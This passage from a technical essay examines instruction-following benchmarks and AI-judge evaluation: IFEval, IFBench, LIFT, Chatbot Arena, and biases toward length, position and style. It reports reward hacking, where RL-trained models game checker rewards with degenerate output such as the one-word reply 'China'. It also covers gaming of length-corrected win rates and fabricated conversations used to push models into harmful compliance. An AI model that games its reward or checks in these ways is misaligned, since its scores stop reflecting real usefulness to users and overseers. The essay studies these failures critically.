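Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether people can predict how training data will affect a model by reading it. They assembled 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary instruction data but change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, so people would presumably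 do better on typical data. A leading language model scored 86% on the same sample, so automated review is a promising addition to human review.

The evidence from production models mostly concerns milder problems. Commercial models contradict true statements and misread ordinary requests, though outsiders can't confirm that instruction data is the cause. But Google DeepMind's experiments traced expressions of doubt about the date in Gemini's output to responses from its teacher model. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic found a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that the company used this finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

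The more alarming results come from settings that developers would normally avoid. Emergent misalignment usually requires a dataset full of bad responses, subliminal learning has appeared mainly between closely related models, and the largest losses of factual accuracy came after 50 passes over the data. The studies of opinions and weakened refusals used realistic data, but they trained small models.

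Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that checking each example is enough. A weaker, more defensible version is that developers can keep out much of the harm if they also check how the examples combine, know which model wrote them, and replace bad responses instead of only deleting them. But developers need to know which behaviours to look for in the tuned model, and a test that covers only familiar situations may not reveal those behaviours.

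## Tests with automatically checkable instructions

Premise 4 is that the tests in use would show if any other premise were false. The tests that are easiest to run give a model instructions that a program can check, such as writing at most 50 words or using no commas. The standard one is IFEval, the source of many scores in earlier sections.

### How IFEval works

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test designed to avoid both human graders, who are slow and expensive, and AI judges, which make mistakes. It uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, because people can disagree about qualities such as whether a text has a funny tone. Some constraints set the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid certain words, or ask for a particular language, all capital letters, a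 postscript or output in JSON.

The test has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. The researchers wrote them by adding random constraints to basic requests, such as a request for an essay. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, like five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to reword the remaining prompts. Without the rewording, a model might do well just by recognising one phrasing. Finally, the researchers checked every prompt by hand.

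Suppose a prompt asks for an email to a landlord about broken heating, with no commas, at most 25 words, and the exact ending "I look forward to your reply." The model's first line is "Here is the email:", followed by "Dear Ms Khan" and "The heating has been off for three weeks. Please send an engineer by Friday." It ends with the required sentence in bold, written in plain text with two asterisks on each side.

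IFEval scores each response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions: the original and those made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Under loose scoring, a constraint counts as followed if any version satisfies it.

| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
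| No commas | Pass | Pass |
| At most 25 words | Fail, with 27 words | Pass, with 23 words after removing the first line |
| Exact ending | Fail, because the response ends in asterisks | Pass after removing the asterisks |

Loose scoring is fairer for the ending, since hardly anyone would object to the bold type. It is less clearly fair for the word limit, because the user did receive 27 words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

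Neither score depends on what the email says, so every result in the table would be the same if the model had replaced the two sentences about the heating with 14 words on an unrelated topic.

Researchers then report accuracy at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints that the model followed, which here is one in three under strict scoring. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where the model followed every constraint, so this prompt counts as a failure under strict scoring and a success under loose scoring. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the prompt level with strict scoring and 85.4% at the instruction level with loose scoring, so an "IFEval score" is hard to interpret without knowing the level and scoring method.

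### How much of a difference is chance

A model's score also depends on which prompts happen to be in the test. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At 80% accuracy on 541 prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 541) = 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 76.6% to 83.4%.

Comparing two models adds a second source of error. If the errors in their scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.7, or 2.4 points, and a lead must reach about 4.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Scores of 82% and 80% therefore don't show which model is better. Under the same assumption, detecting a two-point difference would take about 3,100 prompts.

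Researchers can detect smaller differences if they have both models' results on every prompt, because the two models face the same questions. If one passes and the other fails on 10% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1 / 541), or 1.4 points, and a lead of 2.7 points is statistically significant. Researchers can't do this calculation from published totals. Repeated comparisons also help. In four comparisons by Han and Huang, models tuned on selected data scored 2 to 6.5 points below those tuned on full data. Some of these gaps could be due to chance on their own, but all four went in the same direction.

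These formulas treat the prompts as a random sample of independent questions. But a model that can't count words will tend to fail all the prompts with word limits, so 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint contain less information than 541 unrelated ones. The standard error also doesn't account for how the model would do on other types of constraint.

### Where recent models stand

By 2026, IFEval had become too easy to distinguish reliably between good models. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports prompt-level loose scores of 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 87.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to follow instructions. Sampling error could easily account for that gap. On Multi-IF, a successor with multi-turn conversations in several languages, the same two models scored 78.2% and 66.2%.

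Scores on IFEval are high partly because developers train models on its constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers made training data by combining artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list. The paper also introduces IFBench, a test built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to find out whether models can handle unfamiliar constraints.

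IFBench has 58 new types of constraint, some suggested by people who use language models. One requires two statements for every question. The test's 300 prompts add these constraints to real requests from WildChat. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. By comparison, many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval.

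Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weak evidence for this, because they deliberately made IFBench difficult, and keeping a ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas. One of their training experiments is more convincing. They trained models on IFEval's own types of constraint but with different numbers. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range, so some of what they had learned was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

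Models have since improved on IFBench, and Olmo 3's larger Think model reached 68.1%. The testing company Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index in 2025, according to Ai2 (2026). This gives developers a reason to train for IFBench too, which could eventually make its 58 constraints as familiar as IFEval's 25.

### Using the checkers as rewards

A program that can score a test can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's. They attached as many as six constraints to each training request and rewarded the model for each one it satisfied. The table shows the effect on Tülu 3 8B.

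| Training | IFEval | IFBench | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The same, then checker rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| The same, with checker and quality rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

The 19-point rise on IFBench is far too large to be chance, and the model had not trained on any of IFBench's constraints. So models can learn to follow new constraints by training on others, which gives some support to premise 2. But the model's win rate on open-ended requests fell by over a third.

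Researchers had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts after deleting the constraints from the prompts. It preferred the responses the model gave before it was trained with checker rewards. In an extreme case, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the response to include several unrelated words and highlighted sections. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the required words in bold over and over.

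To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the general quality of a response. Let *V* be the reward from the checkers and *S* the quality score. The final reward is

*F* = *V* + 1 if *V* > 0 and *S* > 7

*F* = *V* − 0.5 if *V* > 0 and *S* ≤ 7

*F* = *V* if *V* ≤ 0

Suppose a prompt has one constraint, scored 1 if the model satisfies it and 0 otherwise. A good answer that satisfies the constraint scores 2, nonsense that satisfies it scores 0.5, and an excellent answer that misses it scores 0. Nonsense can therefore still outscore a useful answer that breaks the constraint with a single extra comma.

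The new reward restored most of the lost quality (last row of the table), and the researchers call it a good solution. However, the improvement on IFBench shrank from 19 points to fewer than five, and with 300 prompts, chance could explain much of a gain that small. The researchers stopped this run after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of the difference.

### Checking the content as well

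*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a project from AI21 Labs, tried to fix the problem in the test itself. It asks a model to write a document from an outline, with constraints on particular sections. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and trace the championships back to the first official tournament. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and an AI judge checks the content. Following the outline accounts for 10% of the score and all the other constraints for 90%.

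The test has 784 tasks. Some have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole response, as in IFEval. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87 | 65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 71 |

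The leading models did worse when the constraints applied to the whole response, even though those tasks had far fewer constraints in total. Oddly, though, GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, equals GPT-5.5 in the last column. Conflicting constraints in some tasks may be part of the explanation. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict. The hockey example already requires an English word in a German text, and such clashes are probably more common when every constraint applies to the same text.

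The content scores are also likely to be too high. People labelled 305 responses to content constraints and rejected 78. The judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, accepted 45 of those 78, and it accepted 68 of them when it had to find the relevant part in a whole document.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using either IFTrain, which rewards only checkable constraints, or LIFT's training tasks, which also reward content. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are instruction-following tests that do not closely resemble either training set.

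| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training mostly improved scores on the tests it resembled. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT's tasks also raised scores on the last two tests, but those gains are under one point and may be due to chance.

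The responses themselves are much better evidence. During training on IFTrain, the median length of the model's answers to separate validation prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its responses had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the possible reward. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model's entire response was "China", and it received full marks.

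This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. The model trained on LIFT's tasks kept writing answers of several hundred words. Those tasks also differ from IFTrain's in topic and format, so the content rewards may not be the whole reason. But a version of LIFT's training data without outlines, which looks much more like IFTrain, didn't cause the collapse either.

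### Instructions that go against habit

Most of IFEval's constraints require things that a well-trained assistant might do anyway, such as using bullet points or adding a title. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle instructions that conflict with the conventions of supervised training. Its 1,012 questions, in Chinese and English, fall into eight categories made by reversing habits that instruction datasets teach. In one question, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using a list or separate paragraphs. In another, it must write three sentences containing one, two and three typing errors. Others require code without comments, or answers to ten easy questions with exactly five correct.

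A program can't reliably check many of these, so the researchers used AI judges. Choosing the best model and prompt for each category raised the judges' agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%.

OpenAI's o3 did best on the English questions, with 75.7%. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 40.3% and ranked fifteenth, down from fifth on IFEval. The reasoning version scored 54.2%, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect and override its habitual responses.

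Reasoning doesn't always help, though. In one category, each question contains a mistake. For instance, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their 20-day total from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct total is 1520, so the model should point out that none of the options is right. In this category, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 5.9% and the non-reasoning version 34.8%, with a similar gap in Chinese. *When Thinking Fails*, which tested more than 20 models, also found that step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on IFEval.

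Zhang and colleagues blame supervised training for the failures, but they compared finished models that differ in many ways. Showing the cause would require training one base model with and without the conventions. A low score doesn't always indicate a fault. A model may fail to give wrong answers on request because it tends to answer truthfully, which most users want, even if it misunderstands this particular request. The researchers say the questions need not be useful in practice, and compare them to IQ test puzzles.

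*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a simpler method to test whether a model follows instructions or just performs the usual task. It pairs the same input with two instructions, one asking for the usual task and the other for a clearly defined alternative. For example, a researcher might ask a model to label a film review as positive or negative, then ask for the opposite label. If the model gives the usual label both times, it can do the task but has not followed the second instruction. Ordinary accuracy scores would not show this failure because they include only the usual instruction.

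### Instructions that go against the conversation

An instruction can also conflict with a pattern earlier in the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told a model, in a user message, to answer every question with "USA". They then added between one and 50 questions, each with the reply "EU" attributed to the model, and asked one more question. The model's answer shows whether it follows the instruction ("USA") or continues the pattern ("EU").

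They tested 13 models on instructions of this kind, each requiring one fixed phrase. Averaged over all conversation lengths, Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. Most models did better when the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. Follow-up experiments on three models suggest this is because the earlier replies were more varied, so there was less exact repetition to copy.

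Reasoning raised Hermes-4 70B's score on the fixed phrases from 2% to 68%. But in some cases the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

How often some models followed an instruction depended on its content. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the required phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was false or expressed a dislike of it. Llama 3.3 complied at almost the same rate in both cases. IFEval would not detect this difference, because its word limits and format requirements rarely conflict with a model's values.

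IFBench scores did not predict how well models followed the fixed-phrase instructions. For the longer responses, the correlation was moderate (0.55) but, with only 13 models, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). So a developer can't assume that a model with a good IFBench score will keep following an instruction throughout a long conversation.

Copying the pattern may not always be a failure to do what the user wants. Someone who asks for "USA", receives "EU" 50 times and keeps asking questions without complaint may have changed their mind or stopped caring. The user's intention is more obvious when the task is translation. Copying the pattern is also a safety problem, because attackers can invent a conversation in which the model has already complied with harmful requests.

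### What a program can't check

A program can score responses to checkable instructions using almost no compute, so developers can repeat the test after every change to their data. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same result, and no judge's preference for long answers affects the score. Failures are also hard to dispute, as when a user asks for no commas and the response is full of them.

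A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The tenant from an earlier section wanted an email that was short, firm and polite enough to protect a lease renewal. A program can count the email's words, but it can't check the tone or determine how short the tenant wanted it to be. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints from real users are hard to check and that their own constraints can seem contrived.

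The instructions that companies write for AI agents are also far longer than IFEval's. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the programming tool Cursor, with user requests that a model drafted and people rewrote. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions, and others specify how to use a tool.

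GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of the constraints on this test, but scored 87.0% on IFEval. It did worst on conditional constraints, at 35.1%. No model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions, and an agent that breaks just one rule out of twelve may still delete the wrong file. Newer models have improved only modestly. Ren and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 66.1% of the constraints.

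This realism makes AgentIF more complex than IFEval. Code can check whether a required keyword is present, but GPT-4o has to judge constraints on style or completeness. Some constraints require both. For example, GPT-4o finds the abstract in a response, and code then counts its words.

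## Tests that rely on human or AI judges

For qualities that a program can't check, such as whether an email is both firm and polite, developers ask people which response is better or have an AI judge score or compare the responses.

### Ratings, win rates and votes

MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, role-play and mathematics. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) scored each model by averaging GPT-4's marks out of ten for its 160 answers.

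A judge can also compare two models' answers and pick the better one. This can rank models differently from scoring each answer separately. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, August 2026) reported that rewriting unclear instructions in the preference data for Mistral 7B raised its MT-Bench win rate from 35.6% to 43.4% but lowered its average score from 5.03 to 4.96.

AlpacaEval uses only comparisons. For each of its 805 requests, the judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three requests would give a win rate of 60%. The first version used text-davinci-003 as the baseline, while AlpacaEval 2 uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so a model can score over 50% on the first and 12% on the second.

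Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, uses human judges. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The visitor learns which models they were only after voting.

The site turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β:

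P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

InstructGPT's reward model used the same formula to compare two responses. Here, software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, with no ties. The odds are 64/36, or 1.78, so A's rating is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or 100, points higher than B's. If B is rated 100 points above a third model, C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

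This requires far fewer votes, but it assumes that a model's strength is a single number. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method also needs an unbiased sample of results and enough comparisons to link all the models. Ratings are also purely relative, so they stay the same if voters become equally stricter with every model.

### What agreement with people means

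Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. The table shows how often the judges agreed on the first question of each MT-Bench pair.

| Judges compared | All votes, including ties (chance: 33%) | Clear preferences only (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
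| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |

The first two rows are the source of the common claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is as good a judge as a person, because a judge can have a higher agreement rate than people do just by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge who picks A agrees with two of the three people.

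The last two rows compare GPT-4 and individual people with the same standard, and here GPT-4 does worse. This is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because each person's vote presumably counted towards the majority. The right-hand column also leaves out the comparisons, about a third of the total, in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

Agreement also depends on how far apart the models are in quality. Among the six models, which ranged from GPT-4 to an untuned LLaMA, it rose from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is usually comparing a closely matched pair.

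These figures are from 2023, and current judges are probably better. But later work shows that matching people's preferences is not enough. *JudgeBench* (2024) used pairs with one objectively correct answer, and a GPT-4o judge picked it only about 57% of the time. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that judges can do well on individual examples and still rank models wrongly, which can happen if a judge's few errors mostly favour the same model. Even in 2026, the AI judge in Goldstein and colleagues' LIFT test accepted more than half of the responses that people had rejected.

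### Position, length and family

To measure the effect of position, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers would be similar, and then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude v1 did so in only 24%. Claude picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent on mathematics and coding (86%) than on the humanities (36%), and position hardly mattered when one answer came from a much weaker model. A simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie, though this doubles the number of judgments.

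To test for a bias toward longer answers, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of every item, with no new information. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. But length still affects GPT-4's judgments in ordinary use. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own normal answers was 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise but still include everything necessary, the win rate was 22.9%.

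The evidence that judges favour their own model family is less clear. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion, partly because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Dubois and colleagues later compared three judges. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus. However, Mistral Large also scored other models generously, and all three judges ranked the models in the same order.

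*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of different models instead of a single judge. This should reduce the effect of judges' bias toward outputs from their own model family, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

### Length control as a regression

Dubois and colleagues tried to correct for length after the judge had given its verdicts. They fitted a regression that predicts each verdict from three terms:

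P(model's answer wins) = σ(*a* + φ × tanh(Δ/*s*) + *c*)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and *a* is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less once the gap is large. The last term, *c*, adjusts for how hard the request is.

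After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose *a* = −0.4, φ = 0.8, *c* = 0 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

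Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% with concise answers to 64.3% with detailed ones. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. It raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4% and lowered that of a tuned Mistral model, whose answers were nearly twice as long, from 34.9% to 30.0%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

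The regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more of what users need, the correction still lowers its score. The regression also doesn't correct for a preference for lists or a confident tone, though developers could add terms for these. The baseline's length is an arbitrary target, since a tenant who asks for a short email wants a short one even if GPT-4 Turbo's version is long.

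Length control can create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that clearly beat the baseline at a similar length. The model then lost only when its answers were short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% with a safeguard that limits φ. Other researchers have gotten high automatic scores with empty responses that didn't address the request.

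### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023, many researchers believed that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added training data, and the models compared much less well with ChatGPT on tests with known answers. The table shows scores on the factual test Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

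| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation didn't help with programming or with MMLU, the test of general knowledge, either. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training and 81% after, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. GPT-4 classified 98% of the tuned model's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but almost everything it said was wrong.

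The crowd workers had no special expertise and little time, so they could easily miss mistakes in a fluent answer. The researchers had also removed coding prompts, one of the areas where the models were weak, because crowd workers couldn't grade them reliably. GPT-4's verdicts followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing people with an AI judge would not have revealed the problem.

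The drop on Natural Questions may come from the test's answer format rather than a loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, and the researchers think that training on conversations conflicted with this format. The gain from 6,000 factual questions may also come partly from learning to answer briefly. But neither explanation supports the claim that the models had caught up with ChatGPT.

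Imitation did make the models less toxic, because they copied ChatGPT's refusals. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models mainly needed better base models. Developers have since released better ones, and they now use far more teacher-written data and choose it more carefully, so the study is no longer a good guide to what student models can do. Its lesson about graders still applies to any test based on overall preference, including LIMA's human study from the same year.

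### Style and substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what AI judges reward. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with an older GPT-4's answers. They asked the judge to rate each response overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness.

The correlation between the style score and the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures may exaggerate the role of style, since a judge that likes a response overall may also give it a high style score.

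One experiment avoids this problem by altering a strong model's responses. Making every response sarcastic lowered the model's score by 96%, and compressing the responses lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each response, so that something described as always true became never true, lowered it by only 13%. The changes weren't equal in size, because tone affects every sentence and a false fact may affect only one. Still, most users would care more about whether an answer gets the main point right than whether it is polite.

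Feuer and colleagues then built SOS-Bench (Substance Over Style) from 19 existing tests with known answers. The table compares Llama 3 8B models after supervised training on two datasets, with and without DPO.

| Training | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
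| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Without DPO, the Tülu model did better than the Magpie model on all three groups of tests, but its score from the AI judge was less than a quarter of the Magpie model's. DPO more than doubled both models' judge scores and slightly lowered their knowledge scores. Choosing a model by judge score alone would mean choosing the one with the lowest knowledge score.

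Tests with known answers don't show whether an explanation is clear or an email is tactful. Gutierrez and colleagues found that standard benchmarks are poor predictors of preferences. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the benchmark ranking and four preference rankings was between 0.04 and 0.20. The study used reward models to simulate these preferences, so the result may partly reflect those models' biases.

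### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Rankings based on human votes are also less reliable when companies can choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could publish the best version and withdraw the others without anyone else seeing their scores. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the leaderboard.

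The highest of several scores reflects luck as well as quality. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the advantage of private testing, but the paper is inconsistent about the result, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

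LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. The operators say that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. They point out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. They estimate that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

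Luck alone could plausibly produce the operators' figure. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard error of 5 points would produce a gain of about 11 points. The identical copies had a standard error of roughly 10 points, which would double the gain.

But versions of a model also differ in ways that aren't luck. The operators argue that a good benchmark should identify the best version. That is true only if the version Arena voters like best is also the best for other users. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Singh and colleagues found that replacing 70% of a training mixture with Arena data raised a model's Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operators reply, correctly, that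 Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so this result doesn't measure the effect on human votes.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the operators skipped the most interesting point in their first response, that companies could hide their low scores. Under a policy LMArena introduced in May 2025, if a company tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score is "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This deals with scores that are high by luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best without publishing the other scores.

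### One judge for filtering and scoring

Developers often have one model select the training data and then use the same model, or a close relative, to score the result. Suppose a judge's score *J* for a response is the sum of its real quality *Q* and a bias *B* towards features such as length or tidy lists:

*J* = *Q* + *B*

Examples with a high *J* tend to have both a high *Q* and a high *B*, so a model trained on them learns both. If training raises *Q* by 2 points and *B* by 3, the same judge will score the model 5 points higher, while a judge with unrelated biases would score it about 2 points higher. Adding test questions doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction on every question.

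The DPO results in the previous table fit this explanation but don't prove it. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback preference data, and a version of GPT-4 also judged Arena-Hard-Auto, but other judges might favour the same features. Style predicted the overall score almost perfectly for all four of Feuer and colleagues' judges, including one from Anthropic. Using a different judge for the final test is a sensible precaution, but developers also need tests with known answers, or human judges who took no part in the filtering.

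### Reference answers, rubrics and experts

Judges do better when they have something to check a response against. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. In one question, the correct cost of some books was $280. GPT-4 could solve it alone, but after reading an answer of $295 it made the same addition error and judged that answer correct. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to six. Having it solve the problem separately and then giving it that solution as a reference reduced them to three.

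Few open-ended requests have a single correct answer, but a developer can write a rubric, a list of specific things to check. For the tenant's email, the rubric might include whether the email states how long the heating has been off, requests a repair date and avoids threats. A judge can check these items more reliably than it can choose the better of two emails, and other people can see and criticise the criteria. The developer should also decide in advance how much each item counts. Feuer and colleagues gave their judges explicit criteria, but the overall verdicts still followed style.

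A rubric only covers what its author thought of, and the grader still has to recognise false statements. Gudibande and colleagues therefore recommend expert graders and harder prompts. Experts can catch errors that crowd workers miss, but they are slower and more expensive. They also don't always agree, as in Sencar and colleagues' study, so a test needs several experts and should report how often they disagree.

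## What test scores do and do not show about alignment with intent

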